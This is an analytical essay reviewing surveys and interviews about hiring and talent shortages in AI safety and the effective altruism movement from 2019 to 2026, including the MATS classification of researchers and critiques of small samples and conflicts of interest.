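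The replies on LessWrong repeated the complaints of 2019. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had just received 500 applications for a machine learning course. It had raised the number of places from 20 to 30 but still rejected many people it considered promising. A self-taught web developer who had spent four years trying to get into the field wrote that people heard "this is an emergency" and also that they could do nothing about it unless they were exceptional programmers living near San Francisco. Others couldn't apply because Anthropic required staff to work in person, including an engineer who was raising a child and could work only part-time from home, and another who lived in Ukraine. At least some of the shortage came from these conditions, which Anthropic had chosen and could have relaxed, though with some drawbacks.

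One reader with a software background was deciding whether to become a research scientist or a research engineer. An older document had described both as scarce. After reading Jones, who described one company's hiring in one month, he concluded that engineers were now scarcer and leaned toward that path.

Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) broadened Jones's claim. Ought, a nonprofit developing an AI research assistant, wanted web developers, designers, product managers and founders as well as engineers. Leaders in 2017 and 2018 had seen no need for more web developers in the movement as a whole, but Ought needed them because it was building a product for people to use.

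## 2023 and 2024: the Meta Coordination Forum surveys and the first look at AI governance hiring

In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and the effective altruism movement lost the second-largest fortune in Todd's count of committed money. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and interest in the risks of AI grew quickly. In August 2023 CEA polled invitees to that year's Meta Coordination Forum. On average they thought 47% of the movement's work should go towards reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

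The 2023 forum met in the San Francisco Bay Area in late September. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* describes it as an invitation-only event for people who worked on building the movement. Such people hire few AI safety researchers. The questionnaire for attendees covered money, the lessons of FTX and the movement's relationship with AI safety, and it dropped the list of skills used in earlier surveys. To find out what AI safety lacked, the organisers wrote separately to 54 experts at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Redwood Research, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute) and other organisations. Nineteen of them (35%) replied.

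### Information security comes first

Justen and colleagues published the answers under the heading "What talent is AI safety most bottlenecked by?", but they had asked the experts whether they would like to see more or less "AI safety outreach, on the margin" to each of a list of groups. Respondents had to assume the outreach would be good, allow for how hard each group was to reach, and try to put no more than four groups under "Much more". A group that the field badly needed could therefore rank low if respondents thought outreach to it would fail.

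Information security experts, who protect computer systems and data from theft and tampering, came first in the 2023 survey. Later writers cite this survey as evidence that AI safety is short of such experts. Academics in machine learning or computer science came next, along with promising PhD students in machine learning. Eleven respondents worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, and the two groups' top choices overlapped.

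| Rank | Governance respondents | Technical respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information security experts | Information security experts and promising machine learning PhD students (tied) |
| 2 | Current policymakers | – |
| 3 | Promising machine learning PhD students and graduate policy students (tied) | Current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |

Three people did both kinds of work and were counted in both groups of eleven. Neither group ranked academics above current policymakers, yet academics came second overall. The places below first were so close that those three people's answers could explain this. If one respondent in a group of eleven had moved an answer up by one step, the group's average would have risen by 0.09, enough to break a tie. Justen and colleagues thought there was a reasonable chance that the differences between the groups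 meant little. Information security came first or joint first in both groups, so this warning doesn't apply to it.

In written answers, many respondents asked for senior people with expertise that outsiders would recognise, such as policymakers with technical knowledge and senior machine learning researchers. When asked what was going badly, respondents complained of too few impressive people who understood the risks, and of "too much funding". The published summary contains no complaints of too little funding, although FTX had collapsed less than a year before.

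Respondents also disagreed about how soon the field needed help. About five thought the next few months were especially important for policy, and four or five thought the next year or two were especially important for the whole field. About eight expected the opportunities to last five to ten years and wanted the field to pace itself. This matters for the ranking because a promising PhD student may not finish for several years, while a security expert could start at once.

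### Asking the employers who hire for governance

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people develop and use AI. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, leaders put policy experts at or near the top of the movement's needs, but few wanted one for their own staff. For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, published in June, Clarke (2023) interviewed "a small number of people" who were hiring in the field at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. He also spoke to two people about technical work that supports governance.

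Every employer Clarke interviewed wanted people for policy development, which means writing concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand was high because chances to get useful policies adopted were becoming more common. In a footnote, Clarke explained that a concrete plan should specify the office that would act, the legal authority it would use, the technical details of the regulation, and what could go wrong.

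He attributed the shortage to the unusual combination of skills the work requires. A policy developer must judge whether a measure would do more good than harm, and must also know how to get it through a particular institution. A philosopher might reason well about whether governments should license AI developers but not know which office could issue the licences, and a former official might have the opposite problem.

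Beyond this, the three kinds of employer wanted somewhat different people. GovAI wanted researchers who could set a valuable research agenda and pursue it with little supervision, and it also valued people who could explain important ideas clearly in writing. Rethink Priorities wanted similar researchers for four subjects, which were the regulation of computing power, the conduct of AI companies, China, and American law. It had just hired a research manager, after the lack of one had held back its growth. Think tanks wanted people who could turn a policy into a plan and start carrying it out. Some company teams wanted people to do the same for their own company's policies. They also wanted separate employees to explain policies to colleagues and build agreement for them, who needed to understand how the company made decisions and needed social skills more than research skills.

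Clarke's two interviewees listed information security among the valuable areas of technical work, as did the experts CEA polled later that year. The interviewees thought the scarcest people were those who could answer a badly defined question, such as how well developers will be able to train AI on many scattered groups of computers. An organisation can hire an outside engineer to answer a precise question, but here much of the work is deciding what to ask. Flynn had described a similar shortage in 2017 when writing about disentanglement research. *AI governance and strategy*, another list of gaps in the field, listed a need for people with technical backgrounds, especially in hardware, and for people with experience of agreements between many parties.

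Some employers also described common weaknesses in junior researchers. Many knew too few facts about how governments make policy or how companies train AI systems, and some were held back by their writing. Others spent too much effort learning who in the field was working on what. Many employers gave this knowledge little weight because newcomers can pick it up quickly. Clarke called these remarks anecdotal, but they are more useful to a student than a vote for "government and policy experts" because a student can act on them.

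Clarke warned that an employer's interest in a kind of person did not mean it would soon advertise such a post, so even these interviews record stated demand. The employers had not necessarily endorsed his lists of skills. He didn't say how many people he interviewed. One reader asked about this, and another asked which countries the needs applied to, since someone well qualified for British policy work may be useless in Washington, but the thread has no reply to either. The interviews also left out government departments, although one commenter argued that a post inside an official body could have more direct effect than a research job. Another commenter later asked about the civil service and the US Congress, because interest in regulating AI had grown rapidly in both countries since Clarke wrote.

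A reviewer who collected the published evidence on AI safety hiring in April 2026 still relied on Clarke for governance, because nobody had published a fuller account since. The reviewer warned that the situation might have changed a lot in three years.

### Leadership comes first in 2024

Rethink Priorities wrote the 2024 forum questionnaire with CEA and 80,000 Hours, and published the results in January 2025. Attendees had 30 minutes at the forum to fill it in, and 25 answered. Rethink Priorities and CEA also emailed a shorter version to about 100 other organisations and received seven responses. They suspected that many of the emails had gone to junk folders.

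Respondents were asked which skills "will be most valuable to recruit for across the EA movement" over the next five years, and rated each from 1 ("very low value") to 7 ("very high value"). Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training the lowest, 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media experience also scored well. Technical skills tended to score lower, and generalist research, forecasting and software development were near the bottom.

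Generalist research ranked first in 2019 among the skills leaders wanted for their own organisations. The 2024 results do not show that employers had stopped needing researchers, because Rethink Priorities asked only about the movement as a whole. Earlier surveys had often produced different answers for the movement and for leaders' own organisations. The format had also changed, so leaders could give everything a 7 instead of making a limited number of choices. Rethink Priorities improved on the earlier forms by asking about traits such as good judgement and honesty in a separate question, so these no longer competed with job skills for votes.

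The high rating for leadership fits the comments from 2019, when leaders wrote that they lacked the management to use the good candidates they had. The rating is harder to apply to AI safety, because respondents wanted only 27% of the movement's money to go to AI and Rethink Priorities published no separate ratings from those who worked on it. The organisers had also picked attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind. When respondents compared kinds of outreach, they most valued reaching rich donors, sympathetic media and current policymakers, which Rethink Priorities thought might be due to the event's focus on communications and fundraising. That focus may also have raised the rating for media skills.

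### What 25 answers and seven answers can support

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average rating is

m ± t × s/√n,

where m is the average, s is the standard deviation (how widely the answers spread), n is the number of answers, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. Take the rating of 3.0 for philosophical training. On other seven-point questions in the 2023 forum questionnaire, the standard deviation was between 1.2 and 1.7, so 1.5 is a reasonable assumption. With 25 answers, t is 2.06 and the margin is 2.06 × 1.5/5, or about 0.6. The interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6.

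The interval for leadership must be narrower, because the average is so close to the top of the scale. If all 25 people answered, their ratings fell only about five points short of a perfect total. The margin would be less than 0.2 if five people gave a 6 and the rest a 7, and only about 0.4 even if one person gave a 2 and the rest a 7. The gap between leadership and philosophy is therefore far too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Two skills half a point apart in the middle of the list could easily change places if a different 25 people answered.

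With seven answers and the same spread, t rises to 2.45 and the margin to 1.4. An average of 3.0 could then mean anything from 1.6 to 4.4, which is from little value to slightly more than middling value. In the smaller survey, only six people rated the skills and only five put a price on hires. When asked how much experience of effective altruism an employee needed, most of the seven respondents thought basic knowledge was enough. If "most" means four, the interval for the share of all such employers who would agree runs from about 18% to 90%. Rethink Priorities strongly advised against generalising from this question.

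These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the respondents were a random sample of a larger group, but the forum's invitees were not.

Small samples also make it hard to detect change. Rethink Priorities repeated several statements about AI safety from the 2023 questionnaire and found one significant difference. Average agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by more than a point on the seven-point scale. With 41 respondents in 2023, 25 in 2024 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference would have to reach about three-quarters of a point to be significant. The one significant difference may also reflect a change in who was invited.

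### Three prices for a hire

Rethink Priorities rewrote the trade-off question to deal with the confusion of 2018. It asked leaders to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money would make them "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant, rather than your most preferred applicant", and how much would make up for "that role not being filled". It then asked them to imagine someone with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire, and say how much money the whole community would need to receive to make up for that person not joining.

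| Comparison | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled over post left empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A comparable person joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

In 2018 leaders valued three years of a recent hire's work at an average of about $1 million for a junior hire and $7.4 million for a senior one. The 2024 figures for an empty post are roughly a quarter and a fifth of those, but this is not evidence that the shortage had eased, because the 2018 question was about losing a current colleague for three years, while the 2024 question was about a prospective hire and gave no period.

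The dollar averages are much less reliable than the ratings, because answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The exact averages for the first comparison are consistent with 19 round-number answers about junior hires and 18 about senior hires, so several of the 25 apparently skipped it. If one of 19 directors had written $1 million instead of $100,000, the junior average would have risen by $47,000, more than half its value. The medians for that comparison, which a single extreme answer affects less, were $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one, about half the averages.

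Half of the respondents thought hiring their second choice for a junior post was worth at most about $95,000 more than leaving it empty. Rethink Priorities noted that this might barely cover the cost of employing somebody. That may help explain why employers reject applicants they like.

*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum thread of July 2025, contains the best criticism of the first comparison. On the averages, hiring the first choice instead of the runner-up adds about a third of the value of the post. One commenter pointed out that an employer should then be equally happy, for the same salary, with the best applicant working about two-thirds of full-time hours or the runner-up working full-time, and doubted that this was true of most jobs. Employers may also overestimate how well they can identify the best applicant. If they ran the same round five times with different test questions,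 they might pick three or four different winners. Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's work tests supports this. Another commenter defended long hiring rounds, because an employer that skipped them might end up with its tenth choice instead of its second.

Respondents put the median lifetime value of a typical recruit to the community at around five times the value of filling the post, for junior and senior people alike. From the averages, Rethink Priorities calculated that a project bringing in one typical junior employee a year would seem to merit a budget of $2 million, though a footnote warned that this does not necessarily follow. The inference is weak because it assumes the new member will find work as useful as a typical hire's. A commenter compared the lifetime figure with the gap in value between first- and second-choice candidates, and objected that the ratio, which is 23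 for a junior on the published averages, implied far more jobs than anyone holds in a career. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that the right comparison was with an empty post. The commenter answered that, apart from a few senior roles, the usual alternative is a slightly less qualified candidate.

Two respondents wrote that they had felt rushed, and one was especially wary of putting a money value on people within minutes. A third commenter would have trusted the numbers more if the survey had asked the same question in several ways to see whether the answers agreed. Moss pointed out that surveyors had worded the hiring question differently over the years and had always received very high sums. He guessed that if the sums were misleading, it was more because leaders gave the answers they thought they ought to give than because they misunderstood the question. He liked the idea of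 a working group that would study the hardest questions at length and present its findings before the forum voted, but thought it would take a lot of everyone's time.

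## 2024: MATS interviews AI safety teams and sorts researchers into three types

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews about the needs of AI safety teams, a narrower subject than the whole movement that the half-hour 2024 forum survey covered. The interviews took between about 15 and 62 hours in total, and one contributor spent four or five months on the project.

People in the field often claimed that AI safety was short of research leaders above all, a claim that yams and colleagues found "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". Mid-sized organisations wanted more leaders, but often cared more about a leader's skill with people than about their research ideas. Most small groups had formed around a founder's vision or found senior advisers early, so they already had plenty of ideas to work on.

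The interviewees included senior researchers, organisation leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. But Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, who managed and edited the project, described the group more narrowly about 18 months later. He told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS had surveyed 31 "leaders or hiring managers" at all the major AI safety labs. The difference matters because strategists and social scientists can have informed opinions about the field without having hired a researcher.

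yams and colleagues doubted that they had enough data on governance organisations and left them out. MATS included a few governance interviews when it repeated the exercise in late 2025. The 2024 findings also mostly concern experimental work on AI systems, because MATS believed that purely theoretical researchers had few jobs or grants to apply for.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorted researchers into three types, which it named itself. An Iterator is a strong empirical researcher who runs an experiment, learns from the result and moves quickly to the next one. The main example was Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who in MATS's view set priorities efficiently and wasted little time between tasks. Inexperienced Iterators may choose a problem simply because they have heard it is useful. With practice, they develop what researchers call taste, an intuitive sense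 of which experiments are worth running and how they are likely to turn out.

Connectors link theory to experiment and set new research agendas. Most can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on a theory, while Iterators rely more on intuition and recent results. The examples included Paul Christiano, Alex Turner and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. When Kidd asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself, Shlegeris said he would probably have them read about subjects such as game theory, evolutionary biology and psychology.

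An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at managing people, running projects and communicating. MATS named no individual Amplifiers but said they made up most of the staff of fieldbuilding organisations, including its own. Kidd later compared the role to that of a technical programme manager in a software company, who coordinates engineers and has to understand their code but writes little of it. He thought effective altruists had been wrong to call every job outside research "operations". MATS had hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for its operations posts in a recent round, so those applicants were not scarce, but few people combined management skills with a technical background.

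Earlier writers had, for example, divided AI safety researchers into research leads and contributors, or into theorists and experimentalists. Shimi (2022), in *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, borrowed a distinction from the economist David Galenson, who had noticed that the art market values some painters most for their earliest pictures and others for their last. Galenson called the first group conceptual innovators, who start with a clear idea of their goal, and the second experimental innovators. Shimi applied the distinction to pieces of research rather than to people, since one thinker may alternate between the two. MATS sorted people because it wanted to know who could find a job or a grant.

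yams and colleagues warned that few people fit one type exactly, and that the types converge as people gain experience. Some of their examples also fit badly with what Kidd said later. He told Haimes that an Iterator has strong research taste but works within an established paradigm, as he had done as a physics student. By that definition Chris Olah of Anthropic is an odd choice of Iterator, because he did much to found the branch of research in which he works. Kidd also described Turner, a Connector in 2024, as great at both kinds of work.

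### Recognising and training each type

The interviewees thought Iterators were the easiest type to recognise. MATS suggested that if two researchers had spent equally long in academia, the one with more papers of the same quality was the better Iterator. Similarly, it suggested that if two applicants had equal scores on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, the faster one was stronger.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that two good papers can differ tenfold in the work they require, and that some researchers build careers on putting their names on as many papers as possible. The commenter also thought CodeSignal tests rewarded speed and familiarity with a few patterns, while employers want senior engineers to write code that others can read and maintain. MATS broadly agreed and said it did not want to rely too heavily on test scores or publication counts. These measures may help a programme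 narrow down a large number of applicants, but they are a weak basis for ranking those who remain.

MATS described training an Iterator as fairly simple. Someone with proven technical ability needs a problem, a supportive community and many experiments to run, and may contribute soon. Someone from outside the field may need six months or more of preparation, though.

Connectors take much longer to develop. Interviewees said that Connectors learn by reading widely and arguing regularly with other researchers, most of whom are busy and work in places that outsiders cannot easily enter. None of the interviewees had a good test for identifying Connectors. A few trusted measures of general intelligence or programming scores, but most agreed that several experts needed to talk with a candidate at length, usually over weeks. An employer can also respect a Connector but have no use for their ideas.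 Asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said there were plenty around "who don't actually have very good ideas".

yams and colleagues thought that Amplifiers develop mainly through ordinary jobs, so outside employers train them at no cost to AI safety. Organisations had often hired Amplifiers with little previous exposure to the field. Yet too few were arriving from other industries, or moving up from technical posts, to meet the demand. MATS suggested more outreach or more training in soft skills, but reported nothing about the salaries on offer.

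Several growing organisations had looked for an Amplifier with strong research vision, but found that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. Existing leaders could supply the vision, so these employers chose people who worked well with others and had some familiarity with AI safety.

### What each kind of employer asked for

MATS ranked the types for three kinds of employer and for independent researchers, who live on grants.

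| Where the researcher would work | Higher priority | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies that build the largest models | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had long lists of experiments they hadn't run and questions that nobody had turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators who could plan and carry out a series of experiments without stopping to write up each result. They also expected very good programming in almost every role, because a weaker developer could easily get lost in their large codebases. Three years earlier, Jones had described the same need for engineers at Anthropic.

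Most small organisations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas, so the founder wanted people to carry them out and had little use for another Connector. These groups rarely needed Amplifiers either, because money was short and the founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. At around 20 staff, organisations developed a strong need for people to manage staff, projects and research. These managers didn't have to generate ideas as well as a Connector or run experiments as fast as an Iterator.

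Academic researchers also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did. Universities study many approaches to AI, and academics liked work that linked today's language models to older ideas in the field.

The ranking for independent research is based on weaker evidence than the others. Funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but would prefer more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS inferred that funders would like independent researchers to work as Iterators. That is a reasonable reading, but funders might reject speculative proposals because most are poor, and still want good ones.

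### Most needed and most numerous

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, disagreed with the ranking for large companies. The team considered managers its most important hire at the time, but was struggling to find someone who had worked in a research or engineering setting, managed people and projects well, and was enthusiastic about its agenda. The commenter also thought MATS had undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible.

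In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote that the company's interpretability team had 17 people, had hired ten during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially. They estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time posts, which would put about a third of them on this team. Anthropic was also advertising a full-time post, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, to support a team of researchers and engineers from San Francisco, New York or Seattle.

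One of the report's contributors replied that a single manager makes room for another 5 to 10 Iterators. The contributor valued such a manager at 2.5 to 5 employees, assuming that the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired those Iterators and that the manager gets credit for about half of the team's output. For each new safety team, the contributor would want to train 1 or 2 Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators.

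Suppose a company wants ten new teams, each with one manager and five Iterators. Failing to find one Iterator would lose it a fifth of one team's work, while it may lose a whole team if it can't find a manager. The company can reasonably call managers its most important hire, but a training programme that wants to fill all the openings should produce five Iterators for every manager. MATS often heard answers in the same proportions, such as 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

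The ratio changes if the company promotes its own staff, as many organisations do. If five of the ten managers are promoted Iterators, the company hires only five managers from outside, but it must also replace the Iterators it promoted. It then needs to hire 55 Iterators, or 11 for every outside manager. The contributor therefore thought programmes should produce fewer Amplifiers than the number of management posts would suggest.

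Crediting a manager with half of the team's work is a rough convention. If five Iterators have already accepted jobs and cannot start until a manager arrives, the manager adds the work of all five. If an existing manager could supervise them almost as well, a new one adds far less than 2.5 people's work. Nobody had measured which case was more common.

The arithmetic reconciles Anthropic's need with a large demand for Iterators, but it also shows that the table's ranking is ambiguous. yams and colleagues defined the ranking as the order in which employers "prioritized" each type, while the reply defended it as a ranking of how many people employers could use. By the first definition, the Anthropic team should have ranked Amplifiers above Iterators. A reader deciding whether to become a manager needs to know both how highly employers prioritize each type and how many people they could use,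 because people of a type with few openings can still be very hard to find.

The contributor also predicted that Anthropic would make the manager's job less demanding if a lack of managers severely limited its growth. Google DeepMind had already done something similar by separating people managers from research leads. If the shortage came mainly from expecting one person to have several skills, dividing the job would relieve it without any new training. In a later advertisement for the same role, Anthropic still wrote that few things could accelerate the team's work more than great managers.

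The MATS contributor and the Anthropic employee disagreed about how to classify research engineers. The contributor regarded them as a kind of Iterator with somewhat different technical skills, and guessed that fellows who had built their own experimental tools could become good research engineers. The Anthropic employee treated them as a separate profile. MATS placed machine learning engineers outside the Iterator type in its table ranking small organisations' needs, so a job seeker can't tell from "Iterators first" how much software engineering an employer wants.

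### "How many CEOs"

Another commenter compared asking current organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A company has one CEO and doesn't want another, even if new companies might benefit the economy.

Suppose ten Connectors have each founded a research group, and each group now wants six more Iterators. Someone who interviews all ten groups will hear requests for 60 Iterators and no requests for a Connector. But those jobs exist only because Connectors founded the groups, and an eleventh Connector who founded a group would create more jobs. Interviews with existing employers can't reveal this, because the eleventh group doesn't exist yet.

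The objection applies to every survey of employers since 2016, but most strongly to this one, because MATS used the answers to judge a type of researcher who may be most useful as a founder of new organisations. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding organisations because the question seemed to depend on wider AI safety strategy, which it considered complicated.

Still, the objection is more useful to a funder than to a typical applicant. If 100 people apply to a fellowship hoping to set research agendas, and two of them could lead a successful group, the other 98 still need an employer. MATS saw many would-be Connectors among applicants to its own and similar programmes but few organisations that wanted them, and concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. Most organisations said they would make an exception for an experienced researcher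 with a record of influential ideas.

Haimes raised a similar worry with Kidd, saying a friend had told him that programmes like MATS were training paralegals and not lawyers, meaning people who help with research but don't originate it. Kidd answered that an Iterator forms and tests hypotheses and doesn't simply carry out tasks. He cited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose applicants propose original hypotheses during a ten-hour test. Haimes had met one or two former fellows who had strong technical skills but were not as good as he wanted at developing and testing a hypothesis. Kidd accepted that MATS sometimes chose the wrong people, and that some mentors taught this skill better than others.

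Kidd also reported that lab leaders say they have more ideas than they can carry out. If they are right, he said, MATS is right to train Iterators. But lab leaders have usually already chosen an agenda they believe in, so their lack of interest in other ideas is poor evidence that the field has enough of them. Kidd made a better argument when he asked people who think every current approach will fail how they would recognise a promising new idea, since their broad reasons for rejecting existing approaches would apply to almost anything.

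### Needs of the teams, needs of the problem

The longest dispute on LessWrong began over MATS's original title for the report, "Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety". A commenter who favours theoretical work objected that this title confused the jobs and grants available now with the work required to make very capable AI safe. The commenter compared experimental research on today's models to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, and thought newcomers deserved to be told so.

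Kidd replied that "talent needs" meant "job and funding opportunities that could use talent", and that MATS was describing these opportunities, not judging which ones should exist. The commenter hadn't known that people used the phrase this way, and another reader found the title misleading for the same reason. MATS renamed the report *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* and added a sentence about the shortage of openings for theorists.

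The commenter then explained how the shortage might sustain itself. Funders rely on recommendations from people they trust, and those people mostly work on established agendas. A young researcher who wants three years to think about the problem from scratch is therefore unlikely to get a grant. Few people apply for such grants, which makes it look as though there is nobody to fund. The commenter admitted that this account of how funders decide could be wrong, and no survey had tested it.

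Even with far more money, Kidd was unsure about giving young researchers no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years if they had no mentors or useful feedback. He suggested doctoral programmes as a source of time and freedom, and offered to consider funding them as a grantmaker on the website Manifund. The commenter answered that a university would judge students by their publications, and guessed that only one or two of the dozen professors they knew on a list of potential supervisors would truly support open-ended work.

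The two sides disagreed less about what employers wanted than about whether employers' opinions should guide newcomers. Kidd's critic could accept his warning that theorists would struggle to find work and still believe the field needed more of them. MATS had already supported several theoretical agendas, and Kidd invited experienced theorists to become mentors because he thought theory especially lacked mentors.

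### One hundred people on one agenda

A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that demand for a type of researcher is a poor guide to how much the next one will achieve. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done most of the easy and valuable experiments, so another Iterator may add little.

A contributor to the report believed that each of the many agendas interviewees worked on could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The contributor also thought that teams benefit from variety, and that five Iterators working with one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more than 30 Iterators alone.

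Anthropic's estimate of 50 full-time posts in mechanistic interpretability gives the first answer some support, because the commenter's figure of 100 people was twice the estimated number of such posts in April 2024. But the contributor thought the figure could rise by "a few" orders of magnitude, to at least 10,000 people, before returns fell seriously. An interviewee can say how many experiments are waiting, but can hardly know how useful the ten-thousandth researcher would be. Growth also depends on managers, whom growing organisations were struggling to find. At five to ten Iterators for each manager, an agenda with 100 Iterators needs 10 to 20 of them.

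The contributor also said the recommendation was temporary and should be read as advice to produce more Iterators and Amplifiers "for at least a few months". Interviewees had disagreed in their predictions about the future. When another reader, apparently thinking of teenagers, welcomed the findings, a contributor warned that teenagers would face the job market of the future rather than the one in 2024.

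### How much the interviews can support

Because yams and colleagues published no counts, readers can judge how strongly interviewees agreed only from phrases such as "several interviewees" and "most orgs". Besides the three kinds of employer and the independent researchers, MATS described the needs of academic labs, which makes five groups. The 31 interviewees would average about six per group if they all belonged to one, but some were policy experts or social scientists, so the average was probably lower.

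If four of six interviewees from a group put Iterators first, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group runs from about 22% to 96%. That range overstates the uncertainty for the biggest companies, because so few have safety teams that six well-placed people might cover most of them. The range is more realistic for small organisations and academic labs, which are more numerous and more varied.

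Anonymity probably helped interviewees speak frankly about whom they would reject, but it also prevented MATS from fully answering its critics. When the Anthropic employee described what their team needed, the contributor could not comment on any particular organisation. Readers cannot check whether MATS had spoken to that team, or whether one company that said more than the others shaped the overall ranking.

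A further difficulty is that MATS sorted employers' needs into its own categories. A manager who asks for "someone who can build our experimental tools" might mean an Iterator or a software engineer, and the interviewer decides which. A second person reading the same notes might decide differently, and MATS reported no check of how often two staff members classifying the interviews separately would agree. The categories still improve on the earlier surveys' option, "machine learning and AI technical expertise", which covered both a person who invents a research agenda and a person who runs its experiments.

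### When a training programme surveys its own network

MATS had its own reasons to prefer some answers. It selects and supports researchers for ten weeks, and yams and colleagues wrote that picking applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. Iterators suit a short programme because they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place, as MATS noted when it decided to admit more of them. If employers had mainly asked for Connectors, MATS would have faced years of expensive work with little to show funders in the meantime.

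The interviewees also had a stake in the findings. Safety teams hire former MATS fellows, and Kidd told Haimes that employers often ask MATS whom to hire. An employer that tells MATS it lacks Iterators can hope MATS will supply them, already selected and partly trained at someone else's expense. It has no similar reason to ask for people who would leave to found rival groups. Some interviewees may also have been MATS mentors, who would benefit directly from more fellows able to run their experiments. MATS didn't publish how many of the 31 interviewees were mentors, funders of MATS or employers of its graduates.

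MATS's relationship with funders is the clearest case of overlapping interests. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was among the donors that yams and colleagues thanked for making MATS's upcoming programmes possible. Kidd said that from the start he tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and to reproduce them. MATS chose its mentors through a committee of the kind of experts Open Philanthropy would consult. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they preferred proposals on established directions, and MATS gave its own mentors' agendas as an example. That preference then became part of the case for training people to work on such agendas.

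Haimes thought the mentor arrangement might be a warning sign, since MATS seemed to choose mentors according to what would bring in money. Kidd denied this. He said Coefficient Giving had discussed research directions with MATS more in the early days, but that MATS had made its choices without consulting it for at least two and a half years. He added that other funders had been more selective about the research MATS should support. His answer makes direct pressure from the largest funder less likely, but the two organisations could still share blind spots because they take advice from similar people.

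Some of the findings count against a self-serving bias, because a surveyor who only wanted to advertise could have left them out. yams and colleagues reported that too many applicants to programmes like their own were inexperienced Connectors, and that ordinary jobs outside AI safety train managers well. They also admitted that attendance at their optional seminars fell as each programme went on. An independent surveyor might have struggled to get an hour with so many senior people, who had reason to talk to MATS because they relied on it for staff. MATS could have published how many of the 31 interviewees were mentors, funders or hiring employers, which would have let readers allow for these ties without identifying anyone.

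## 2024 to 2026: what training programmes and funders did with the findings

In 2024 MATS wrote what it would do differently after its interviews, so its later record can show whether a survey changed a training programme. The best evidence would be a statement from MATS that the interviews changed a particular decision. If MATS had already planned a change, the interviews can at most have confirmed it. A change that only matches a finding may have had other causes, especially if it came years later.

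### What MATS changed

MATS concluded that it should weight its selection towards Iterators, who could often do a Connector's job once they had enough experience. It would also avoid selecting strongly against Amplifiers, because the field needed them to expand existing groups and start new ones. For Connectors, it would act less like a bootcamp and more like a residency, so that it did not judge them too heavily on a few weeks' output.

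MATS presented these conclusions as changes to its plans based on the interviews. It also wrote that it had been considering some directions before the interviews began, and it had already committed to running fewer optional seminars.

The shift towards Iterators had also started earlier. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS called it "our most empirical research dominated cohort", and must have admitted it before most of the interviews took place.

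MATS then grew quickly. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) gives figures for summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives them for the following year.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors grew fivefold while the number of fellows nearly doubled, but the ratios are hard to compare because some mentors now share projects. These counts don't divide the fellows by type. In autumn 2025 MATS thought that the share of strong Connectors had fallen over the years, although their number had risen as the programme expanded.

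The interviews may not have caused that fall, because MATS doesn't choose most of its fellows directly. For winter 2024–25, MATS said it selected advisers, who selected mentors, who selected fellows. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in a summer cohort and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them. It accepted the tenth that advisers rated highest, rejected roughly the bottom 40%, and decided on the rest partly by past ratings and partly by how much variety they would add. If most successful mentors want Iterators, MATS will admit Iterators regardless of what its interviewees said. Kidd said that even Shlegeris, one of MATS's examples of a Connector, typically trains Iterators.

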